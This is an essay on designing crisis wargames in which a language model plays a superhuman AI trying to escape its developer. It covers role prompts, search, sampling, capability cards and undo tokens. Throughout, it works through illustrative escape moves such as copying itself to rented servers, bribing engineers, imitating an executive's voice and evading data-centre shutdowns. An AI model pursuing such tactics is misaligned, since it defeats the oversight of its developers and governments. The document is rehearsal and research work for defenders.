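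The AI role doesn't require imitating an ordinary person, so these scores don't justify choosing a small model for it. Planning and imitation are better judged separately, since a model that plans well may still sound dull and formal. If other models play the engineers and ministers, the designer may want a different model for those roles, because officials who follow every security rule would make an escape look harder than it is. A stand-in that expects real people to be this careful would also overlook mistakes it could exploit, such as an employee leaving a password on a note.

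### What to put in the role prompt

The role prompt should mostly describe the AI's situation, with little about its brilliance. The model can reason from a goal, a list of resources, a deadline and a clear statement of which moves the exercise allows. After the Arctic game, NSI recommended fixing a long-term objective at the start and having the model record, on each turn, which alternatives it had considered and why it rejected them. This record would help a facilitator distinguish plans the model rejected from plans it never generated. If the model rejected a plan, changing the goal or the permitted moves in the prompt can correct that. A new prompt can produce a missing plan only if the model already has the necessary knowledge and the wording happens to bring it out. Asking for many plans may turn up more, but that adds computation and would work without telling the model it is superhuman.

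No published study seems to have tested the superhuman prompt in a crisis game, though the test would take few resources. A designer could run the same opening many times with two prompts, one describing a superintelligence and the other a competent security specialist with the same goal and resources. Someone would then summarize every plan in plain language, and specialists who didn't know which prompt had produced it would estimate its chance of success. If the superintelligence's plans were rated higher only when the specialists read the original text, the prompt would have improved the writing but not the strategy.

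## What extra computation and search add

A designer can also give the stand-in more test-time compute, which is computation used while a model produces an answer rather than during training. The stand-in can then reason for longer, write a hundred plans and submit one, or have other copies of itself criticise a plan. It can also search by generating many possible moves, estimating where each leads, and choosing among them. In crisis games, the stand-in has plenty of time to do this while the human players discuss their next move.

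Most of the evidence comes from board games, puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Nobody has such a program for a plan to escape from a company's servers, which limits how far the results carry over.

### Longer reasoning

The simplest method is to let the model write out more reasoning before it answers, so that it can compare options, find a mistake and start again. The gains typically level off as thinking time grows, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI.

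The test itself, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out by experiment what each control does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, under two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% under one and 99.9% under the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

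| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. More effort mostly helped under the Standard harness, although low effort did worse than none. Under the Provider Adapter harness, more effort made almost no difference.

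The higher score apparently came from keeping the results of earlier reasoning. It did not come from more computation, since where both harnesses solved a game, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two changes tripled the company's scores, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

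A crisis game could easily waste a stand-in's reasoning in the same way. If the facilitator opens a new conversation every round and pastes in only the public record, the model has to guess why it hired a particular contractor two rounds earlier. The designer should preserve the model's private reasoning between rounds, or at least have it keep detailed notes. How much this would help is uncertain, because a minister may react differently to the same move the second time. ARC Prize points out that its games, by contrast, have fixed rules and goals, so a player can learn what a button does by pressing it.

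### Sampling many plans

A model can also write many separate plans and submit the best one. If each plan independently has a probability *p* of being good, the chance that *n* plans include at least one good one is

chance of at least one good plan = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If, for illustration, 2% of the stand-in's plans were good, 100 plans would contain at least one good one with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

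The stand-in still has to recognise a good plan. Suppose it uses a judge, perhaps another copy of the model, that passes 80% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. On average, 100 plans include 2 good ones and 98 bad ones, and the judge passes 1.6 of the good and 9.8 of the bad. If the stand-in picks at random from the plans that pass, it chooses a good one about 14% of the time. That is seven times the 2% rate for a single plan, but far below the 87% chance that at least one of the 100 plans is good.

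Writing 1,000 plans would almost guarantee at least one good one, but the share of good plans among those the judge passes would still be about 14%. A better judge would help much more. If it passed only 1% of bad plans, the share would rise to about 62%. If it never passed a bad plan, 100 samples would give an 80% chance that at least one good plan gets through. The chosen plan then goes to the game's adjudicator, who can make the two errors described earlier.

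If the model never produces the necessary idea, *p* is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of samples. *p* varies between problems, so an average can be misleading.

The gain from a second try can be modest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a set of 48 difficult mathematics problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro, an older model, solved six of them in each of two runs and eight different problems across both. Epoch AI has since published a much harder test, FrontierMath Erdős, with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

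Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models made one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups, and its total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

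Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, record how often repeated attempts succeeded:

| Problem | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 in total | 0 | – |

Repetition mattered for the three problems on which some attempts failed and others succeeded. Problems 74 and 126 needed only one attempt, and every attempt failed on the other 56. After 172 failures, the average chance of success per attempt on those 56 was probably below 2%. The failures don't show whether each problem had a small chance of being solved, in which case a hundred more attempts might produce a solution, or whether most had no chance at all.

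The comparison of 2 solutions with 5 also depends on the budget limit. Astra solved problem 1 in the original run too, but that solution cost $405. Epoch AI had metered the spending at an older model's prices, which understated the cost and allowed Astra to exceed the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded the solution.

One system's repeated failure to solve a problem doesn't show that others can't solve it. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Similarly, a different model may easily find a crisis plan that a stand-in misses in a hundred samples.

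A hundred samples may also contain far fewer than a hundred distinct ideas. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. A designer should count the different approaches among the stand-in's plans before concluding that they cover the possibilities. If 90 of 100 plans begin by copying the AI to rented servers, they include few alternatives to that first step.

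### Copies that criticise one another

A judge that rejects a plan can also explain what is wrong with it. One copy of the model could propose an escape, a second could look for flaws as the company's head of security would, and the first could then revise the plan. The second copy may notice something the first overlooked, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots.

In the earlier example, 14% of the plans that pass one judge are good. Adding a second, equally accurate judge raises that share to about 57% if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, but leaves it unchanged if it makes exactly the same mistakes. A designer may therefore get more from a critic made by another company, or from one that has information the planner lacks.

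The planner also has to make good use of the criticism. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling a language model's personas and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. Another copy of the model and three outside AI reviewing tools reviewed their drafts. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

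The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved almost every engineering problem without help. They had also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and built their papers around what was left.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the authors later raised, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that went well beyond the evidence. The copy that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a different experiment. The reviews mixed the most serious criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When one of the outside tools was more lenient, both agents cited its verdict in their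 final reports.

The agents also used less than half of their model budget. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. A model given more computation therefore may not use it, or may not use it to look for new ideas.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. A repeat on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, did reproduce nearly all of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

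An Erdős problem has an exact statement and a program that can check a solution. The researchers' questions had neither, so the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. A rogue AI's plan is much more like the research questions. Some parts can be checked, such as whether an exploit runs on a copy of the company's network or whether the AI can afford the servers it wants, but whether the safety team will believe a cover story is a matter of judgement.

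If a critic in a crisis game objects that the company will notice the copying, the stand-in might respond only by adding "unless the company notices" to its plan. The harness could prevent this by discarding any plan the critic has rejected several times and starting a fresh copy of the stand-in that has never seen it. A written instruction to start over may not be enough, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore.

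### Looking ahead

Lookahead extends the search to the other players' responses. The stand-in proposes several moves, and a second model predicts how the company, the government and everyone else would respond to each. The stand-in then proposes follow-ups to those responses. After two or three rounds, a judge estimates how close each branch has brought the AI to its goal. The stand-in plays the first move of the best branch and searches again once it has seen the real replies. Lookahead relies on predictions, unlike an "undo" token, which lets the AI side take back a move after seeing what actually happened.

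The number of branches grows quickly. With five possible moves and three plausible sets of replies to each, there are 15 branches after one round and 3,375 after three. Game programs therefore concentrate on promising branches. A common method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores repeatedly and spends most of its computation on the branches that have gone well so far.

Wrong predictions can lead a search to the wrong move. Suppose the stand-in can either copy itself abroad or lobby a minister. Copying has a 60% chance of success if the company does nothing and 10% if it inspects its outgoing traffic, while lobbying has a 30% chance either way. If the second model puts the probability of an inspection at 20%, copying appears to have a 50% chance of success, so the stand-in chooses it. But if the true probability is 80%, copying has only a 20% chance, and lobbying was the better move. A wider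 search considers more plans, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only because of such an error.

Board games avoid much of this difficulty because their rules determine what each move does. A language model can write those rules as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a model received a description of a game and records of random play, and wrote a simulator. Software tested the simulator against the records and sent errors back to the model to correct. Tree search then used the simulator to choose moves. For games with hidden cards or pieces, the model also wrote code to guess what the player couldn't see.

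Lehrach and colleagues tested search with a simulator on ten games, four of them newly invented. In nine of the ten games, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when that model chose its moves directly. The search needed no further training, but *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it relies on the simulator having the rules right.

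A player that relies on a nearly perfect simulator can still lose more often than one with the correct rules. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) built a small game with a tie-break rule that decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule could pass the usual test with a perfect score, and it was at least 98% accurate on the positions the search visited. Yet a player using it scored 40.4% over 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for a player with the correct rules.

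The usual test missed the rule because it relied on random games. If a rule appears in a share *r* of random games, the chance that it appears in none of *N* games is (1 − *r*)^*N*. A test of 100 games would therefore miss a rule that appears in one game in a thousand about 90% of the time. Adding examples did not fix the simulators either, because the models translated the rules they were given and did not infer the missing one. In another small game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent program exposed a fault that had made the player lose every time.

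Aguilar Martín designed these games to bring out the problem, so they don't show how common it is, but a crisis game is likely to have the same weakness. A model that predicts officials' behaviour is tested mostly on ordinary weeks. It may be right about nearly all of them but wrong about the night when a minister has to decide whether to cut off a data centre, and the events of that night may determine the outcome of the game.

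The designer also has to choose which model predicts the replies. If the stand-in searches with the same model that will adjudicate, it will tend to find plans that succeed under that model's rulings, whether or not they would work in a real crisis. Using a different model makes this less likely, but its predictions may differ from the rulings in the game.

### Programs that agents write to play for them

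An agent can do most of its searching before the game starts by writing a program to play in its place. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI agents a description of a game, an interface and an empty file. Each agent played practice games, investigated its losses, rewrote its program and decided when to stop. The finished program played on unfamiliar maps or from unfamiliar starting positions without calling the model.

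The games included an unpublished dungeon game, the real-time war game StarCraft II, and Civilization, in which players build and conquer empires. Practice raised the success rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with programs that agents wrote without access to the game. In the hardest Civilization setting that the agents attempted, GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs, and each won all 16 of its test games.

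Those three programs did worse in seven other Civilization settings, where they won 74% of the games that reached a result. The drop came mainly when they faced a second opponent. This would be a serious limitation for a stand-in, which usually faces a company, a safety team and at least two governments at once.

The agents also tested their final versions poorly. In 65 of 91 sessions on the dungeon game, the last test used only starting positions the agent had already tried. Huang and Xiao paused some sessions and gave one copy of the agent fresh test positions while another kept the old ones. For Claude Fable 5, fresh positions improved the final program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 points. Two other models showed no clear gain.

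This approach needs a fixed set of moves, fast practice games and a result that software can score. Payne's nuclear tournament largely meets these conditions, with its ladder of 30 options and its count of territory, so an agent could probably write a program to play it. An open-ended game, where people describe their moves in words, does not meet them. An agent could practise for such a game against language models playing ministers and engineers, but its program might learn to exploit those models' habits and then fail against people.

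Where such a program is feasible, a designer can run it cheaply and have it play every group of participants in the same way. Specialists can also read the code to see why it made a move.

### Computation in place of a stronger model

If extra search could fully replace training, a designer could turn an ordinary model into a superhuman player by running it for long enough. Andy Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a self-taught program that uses tree search to choose moves.

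On a nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search. More training can't reduce the search below a single position, and for any one program the gains from additional search eventually levelled off.

Jones also found that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that Hex players might likewise be drawing from a pool of strategies, but said that the match could be a coincidence.

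The lottery is like sampling plans with a perfect judge, because everyone can see which number is highest. A stand-in that can't tell its best plan from its tenth best would gain less from doubling its computation.

Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). But each of their programs, like Jones's, learned a single game with fixed rules.

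Results with language models since 2025 are less uniform. In Connect Four, Aguilar Martín had a model write a simulator and then search it. This combination won 29 games to 1 against the same model choosing moves directly. All of the paper's experiments together cost about $2. Search can evidently make up for a lot of missing skill in a game with simple rules.

Only Astra solved any of the Erdős problems within the budget. Epoch AI did not test whether the other models would have matched it if given more money.

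Huang and Xiao's agents offer some evidence that extra computation might not make up for a weak approach. At StarCraft II's highest difficulty, every program by Claude Fable 5 lost all of its test games, while Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 out of 16. In Civilization, one GPT-5.6 Sol session ran for about 190 hours and played some 300 versions of its program before someone stopped it. The final version lost all 16 of its test games, although two other sessions with the same model won 12 and 16.

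In the dungeon game, the stronger model, Astra, also cost less per successful test game, at 19 cents compared with $1.07 for Fable 5. A designer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to pay for the strongest available model before paying for extra samples.

### From stronger models to a superhuman one

A designer could also run the same opening with several models of increasing ability, measure how much better each does, and extend the trend to a superhuman system. The Hex experiments give this idea some support, because performance improved smoothly with computation and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to part of Jones's data and accurately predicted how well a program would play with more search. But Hex has a known standard of perfect play, and the programs in each comparison all used the same method.

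A few data points rarely determine which curve to extend. Suppose three successive models win 10%, 18% and 31% of their games. A straight line predicts that the sixth model in the series will win about 62%. If the ratio of wins to losses instead doubles with each model, the sixth will win about 78%. A curve that levels off at 50% also passes close to all three points and predicts 48%.

The trend may level off. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, suggest that skill at a particular game may rise with general capability only between a floor and a ceiling. In a crisis game, the adjudicator can impose the ceiling. An adjudicator who approves only 70% of sound plans limits a player whose plans are all sound to a 70% success rate. The trend would then flatten even if the models kept improving.

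The opposite error is to assume that a long run of failures will continue. Huang and Xiao found that models improved in steps from one generation to the next. At StarCraft II's Elite difficulty, Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, Fable 5 averaged a 59% win rate, and Astra won 12, 16 and 16 out of 16 games in its three sessions. Someone who had tested only Opus 4.8 and weaker models might have concluded that language models couldn't win at that difficulty. Similarly, several models in a row could fail to escape in a crisis game, and the next could succeed because it was the first to notice that a contractor's account still had access.

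Successive models may also differ in how cautious their developers trained them to be, as well as in ability, and a harness that suits one may hold back another. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart for the same model, as large a gap as many between generations. A designer would need to test each model with more than one harness before attributing an improvement to the model.

The superhuman system might also rely on a method that none of the tested models tries. A trend in win rates reflects how well the models use familiar methods such as persuasion, hacking and hiding, and gives no information about methods that first appear at a higher level of ability.

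Extending the trend by one generation is much more reliable than extending it to a superintelligence. A designer can test this by fitting the curve to the older models, predicting how the newest one will do, and comparing the prediction with its actual results. An accurate prediction would support using the curve for the next model, which may be close to the AI in the first rounds of a game set a year ahead.

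## Capability cards and rules that favour the AI side

If longer reasoning and wider search don't make the stand-in good enough, the designer can change the rules so that its moves succeed more often. Developers of computer strategy games have long done something similar. The programs that play these games are often weak, so developers give them extra resources or let them see the whole map. In a crisis game, the designer can write a capability card, a rule that grants the AI role a stated ability, such as a higher chance of success at a certain kind of action.

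### What a card has to state

A card that says only "the AI is superhumanly persuasive" leaves everything to the adjudicator. One adjudicator might let the AI win over a junior minister, and another might give it the whole cabinet. A usable card states what the AI can do, within what limits, at what cost and from which round, and how defenders can respond. Here is an invented card for an AI trying to escape from its developer:

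| Part of the card | Text |
|---|---|
| Ability | The AI can imitate the voice of anyone it has heard. When it tries to deceive someone by telephone, it rolls two extra dice. |
| Limits | One call per round. It can't imitate someone the target can see. |
| Cost | The call uses one of the AI's two actions for the round. |
| Availability | From round 3. |
| Defence | If the company confirms requests by calling back on a known number, the AI loses the extra dice. |

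The facilitator can keep the defence secret, so the players have to think of it. A good adjudicator would also accept other sensible precautions that the card's writer didn't foresee.

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries commissioned the 2023 REAIM war game for a summit on responsible military AI. Students played two rival countries, two companies, an aid organisation, a drug cartel, insurgents and a group of hackers. The game had cards for 26 AI capabilities, each with three levels. At level I of the cyberattack card, an AI could take over many computers and use them to overwhelm a website. At level II, it could get into a particular person's system by passing itself off as legitimate. At level III, it became a virus that kept changing to defeat countermeasures.

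The rules in de Nooijer and Stolk's *REAIM War Game* made these abilities slow and expensive to get. Factions could develop only level I in the first turn, level II from the second and level III in the third, and they needed each level before trying for the next. They paid for every project and then rolled for it, with a 40% to 80% chance of success. The chance rose by 10 points for every other faction that already had the capability. A faction that started with nothing and made one attempt per turn would therefore have a 6% (0.4³) to 51% (0.8³) chance of reaching level III.

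A designer may not want that much luck in the AI role. If the scenario assumes that the AI becomes more capable every round, many sessions would end before the AI got the ability the players had come to rehearse against. Handing over the card at a fixed time would be simpler.

The REAIM game also limited each unit's capabilities to four for a ship, two for an aircraft, and one for a group of people. Players wrote them on the back of the unit's card and revealed them only when they used them, so opponents had to guess what they were facing. When a faction announced a move, the others could argue that it would fail and reveal capabilities such as an AI that finds and fixes software flaws. The facilitator then set the chance of success in steps of 10%, and the faction rolled a ten-sided die. The worst roll, which came up one time in ten, led to a second roll with an even chance of a mishap,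 so about 5% of moves went badly wrong.

But a REAIM card had no fixed value in these rolls. The facilitator weighed it as one more argument, so a language model that argues well could get far more out of the same card than a human player. Fixed bonuses avoid this as long as the adjudicator judges the plan before looking at the card. Otherwise the AI may benefit twice, once because the ability impresses the adjudicator and again from the bonus on the dice roll.

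### What extra dice do

In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, and nobody plays the AI. According to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, teams develop technologies that raise their scores. For example, automated propaganda adds 1 to a team's "soft power", which the team uses to shape public opinion or legislation. The facilitator resolves actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success.

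Suppose a designer borrows these dice for a capability card, and one success is enough for the action to work. Each die fails with probability 2/3, so with *n* dice

chance of success = 1 − (2/3)^*n*

| Dice | Chance of success | Gain from the last die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | – |
| 2 | 5/9 (56%) | 22 points |
| 3 | 19/27 (70%) | 15 points |
| 4 | 65/81 (80%) | 10 points |

The voice-imitation card adds two dice, so it would raise the chance of a one-die attempt from 33% to 70% if the action needed one success. If the action needed two, the attempt would be impossible with one die and would have a 26% chance (7/27) with three. The effect of a card that adds dice therefore can't be judged unless the rules specify how many successes an action needs.

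The extra dice do nothing to help the stand-in choose the right action. Suppose it can either attack the power grid or persuade a contractor to lend it an account. The grid attack would give it only a 10% chance of escaping even if it worked, because investigators would be everywhere the next day. The contractor's account would give it a 60% chance. These are its overall chances of escape:

| Choice | With one die | With three dice |
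|---|---|---|
| Attack the grid | 3% | 7% |
| Persuade the contractor | 20% | 42% |

The card roughly doubles the chance of escape whether the player attacks the grid or approaches the contractor, so approaching the contractor is still six times as likely to succeed. A stand-in that attacks the grid with three dice is less likely to escape than a better strategist who approaches the contractor with one.

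A card for only one kind of action can make the stand-in's choices worse. If it has extra dice for hacking but not for persuasion, it may attack the grid just because it has a hacking card. A human player could make the same mistake. The designer can test for this by running the same opening with and without the card and comparing both the plans and the results.

Some capability cards give the stand-in an idea it would not have produced itself. For example, a model may phone an engineer in the chief executive's voice only because a card lists that ability. In such cases, the designer came up with the idea and the stand-in only identified a situation where it applied.

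A role prompt can make a model worse at following explicit rules, so designers shouldn't rely on the stand-in to enforce a card's once-per-round limit. Software can count the uses and roll the dice.

### Ideas from the Army War College

In 2019, the US Army War College brought together about two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how a wargame could represent something smarter than its players. The college wanted methods that its own designers could turn into a game within ten months and without new funding. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain*, whose writer took part as an invited expert, describes the group's proposals, most of which required no new technology.

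A chess clock could represent an AI that thinks faster by giving its side more time for each move. With a language model, the extra time alone changes little, since the model usually finishes before the humans do. The harness has to use that time for longer reasoning or more candidate plans, both of which have limits. The facilitator can instead give the human players less time, which doesn't improve the AI's plans but leaves the humans less able to find the flaws in them.

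The experts also suggested putting more people on the AI's side, so that it could think through more options at once. A designer can easily add more language models instead. Copies of one model share blind spots, so models from different companies more closely resemble a larger team.

Another suggestion was to give the AI's side better information. The umpire could tell it where every piece is now and tell the other side where the pieces were a turn or two ago. This suits a language model well. Snow Globe already lets players hold different records of the game, so a designer could show the stand-in some of the company's internal messages, as if it had broken into the email system. The stand-in would then have less need to predict what the safety team will do, and reading opponents was a weak point of the models in Yin and colleagues' tests. The human players need some way to hide their plans,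 such as meeting in person, because they can't set a trap for a stand-in that sees everything.

The other side's orders could also take effect a turn or two late, to represent staff work that an AI might do instantly. The experts suggested combining this delay with outdated information. For example, the AI might move to a different data centre every round, while the players know only where it was in the previous round. If they order that data centre disconnected and the order takes effect in the next round, it comes two rounds after the AI was there. The players can catch the AI only by predicting where it will go, so even a stand-in with no strategic ability could evade them for a long time.

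A designer has to match the delay to the time a round represents. In the Montréal version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a round represents one to three months, so a one-round delay would mean a government takes up to three months to disconnect a data centre. The same rule would be realistic in a game where a round represents a few hours.

The experts would also have put the AI's side in one room and split the other side among several rooms, with every message passing through the umpire. With a language model, the software can let the AI's copies read a shared record immediately, while the company and the ministry wait for the facilitator to deliver their messages. This represents an AI whose copies coordinate better than human institutions do. If the scenario assumes that the copies can't communicate, each should have its own record instead.

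For computer wargames, the ideas included crowdsourcing the AI side's moves, sending the other side false messages and replacing players with existing AI programs. The experts recommended designing the software so that newer AI programs could replace them. Anyone who runs crisis games with a language model as a stand-in today would have reason to do the same.

The college was simulating an AI that helps one headquarters defeat another, and it hoped to get senior leaders to fund such a system. "They just have to see it," one participant said. "Once they see it, the money will follow." Designers of a game with that purpose have a strong incentive to make the AI look good. The meeting produced ideas but no measurements, so it provides no evidence of how large any of these advantages should be.

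### Pauses and second chances

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, proposed a role-playing game with the working title "AI Takeover RPG". The players would jointly play an AI, or a group of AIs, that secretly wants to take over the world. A game master would play everyone else, including the company that built the AI. He suggested different rules for two kinds of AI superiority.

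The players could represent their AI's speed by pausing the game at any moment, talking for as long as they liked and questioning the game master about the world. If their AI ran fast enough, they could announce that it had done a year of research in an instant. Pauses are easy to arrange with a language model, because the software can hold the game while the stand-in reasons, searches or asks the adjudicator for facts. A designer should limit the questions to what the AI could plausibly find out. It may be fair for the stand-in to ask which engineers have access to the backup servers, but if it asks which engineer would accept a bribe, the adjudicator has to do the stand-in's thinking.

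Tokens that let the players undo their last move would represent judgement. The players would gain another token each time the AI improved itself, and could use several at once to go back further. Kokotajlo reasoned that an AI with better judgement would have foreseen the bad result and never made the move.

Unlike a card, a token can improve the stand-in's choices. In the earlier example, the stand-in ranked copying itself to rented machines first (a true chance of 15%), bribing an engineer second (10%) and lobbying the minister last (25%). With one token, it can try the rented machines and then the bribe, which gives it about a 24% chance of success (1 − 0.85 × 0.90), almost as good as choosing the minister at the start. With two tokens, it can also lobby the minister, and its chance rises to about 43%. No number of tokens lets it try the plan with a 60% chance, because it never thought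 of that plan.

Whether an undo token represents judgement or luck depends on the details of the rule. If the stand-in can undo a failed action and roll again, the token is worth the same as one extra die. To prevent this, the facilitator can rule that the same action will fail again, so the stand-in has to try something else. The stand-in must also recognise when to go back, because a move that works as intended can still cause a defeat three rounds later.

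Undoing a move is harder in a crisis game than in Kokotajlo's proposal, because the governments and companies are played by people, who can't forget that the AI has just tried to bribe an engineer. The facilitator can avoid this problem by resolving the move privately and letting the stand-in decide whether to keep it before anyone else hears of it. But the stand-in then sees only the immediate result, since the other players haven't responded yet. When models play all the other parts, the software can restore an earlier point in the game exactly.

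A game much like the one Kokotajlo imagined appeared in 2023. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes how the game grew out of a project he had mentored at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Several players together play one misaligned AI, and a game master plays the humans who oppose it. Kokotajlo has said the game was designed almost entirely to be fun, so its rules are a source of ideas and not evidence about real AI systems.

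In The Treacherous Turn, the players spend "compute points" on computational actions that take a certain amount of game time, according to the game's *Web Tool*. Each player usually manages one of the AI's specialisations, with its own upgrades and insights. The AI therefore draws on several people's ideas, but its compute points limit how much it can think about at once.

The AI can also lack useful knowledge. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page summarises an introductory scenario in which the players portray a game-playing AI that tries to maximise expressions of human happiness. The AI starts in confinement, with special knowledge of the physical world, agents and reasoning but not of computers, although many of the obstacles are digital.

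With language models, a designer could tie compute points to real computation. Each point would let the model generate another candidate plan or reason for longer, instead of adding dice. The players would then face whatever benefit the extra computation brings, which may be small. A different model could handle each specialisation, with all the models sharing one budget. Giving the AI an area of ignorance is harder, because a model can't be relied on to ignore what it knows about computers. The adjudicator may have to reject moves that require the missing knowledge.

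### Chess without a rook

Capability cards and favourable rules are meant to let a weaker player represent a stronger one. Chess offers a way to check how far an advantage can replace skill, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without one of the usual pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine far stronger than any human, has versions made for such games. A human who starts a rook ahead of Leela resembles a stand-in with a powerful card, since each has an advantage to make up for having less skill than the AI they play against or represent.

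The table draws on Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Nakamura's results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions of Leela on his home computers.

| Engine starts without | Human opponents | Time for each human player | Engine's score |
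|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Strong players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 22 out of 31 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 44.5 out of 59 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 out of 16 |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | 15 out of 18 |
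| Its queen, while the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | 14 out of 34 |

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in slow games, a human needs a rating of about 2400 to score half the points against its engine when the engine plays without a rook, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight. By this estimate, an extra rook makes an international master, the rank below grandmaster, equal to a superhuman opponent. If a crisis game only had to produce the right winner, a large enough advantage could likewise let a mediocre player stand in for a superhuman AI.

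But how much skill a rook replaces depends heavily on time. Without a rook, the engine played at the level of a 2321-rated player in Jerusalem and a 2909-rated one in blitz against the top grandmasters, a difference of almost 600 points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a match in which the engine played without a knight against the grandmaster Liang. He lost six and drew four of the games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, and won one and drew three of the others. A designer who gives the AI a strong card and also hurries the human players may therefore strengthen the AI much more than the two rules would suggest separately.

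Practice also changed the results. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed in the queen-for-knight challenge, and only Xiong finished ahead. He had a losing record on his first day, and said that many very fast games against a version without its queen had helped him. People in a crisis game usually face the AI only once, so a capability card that lets it beat them may not be enough against a group that has faced it before.

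In Jerusalem, people who played a chess engine with an extra rook still had to play accurately to win. Nobody beat the engine with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess engine, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. A language model standing in for a superhuman AI can likewise use a capability card to get into the company's backup servers, then waste the advantage in the next two rounds.

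The humans won by simplifying the position until their extra material decided the game, while the engine won by keeping it so complicated that the humans eventually made a mistake. A stand-in with good cards would probably win more like the humans, by making ordinary moves that happen to work. It might succeed as often as a superhuman AI, but the players would get little practice at handling moves whose purpose they can't see.

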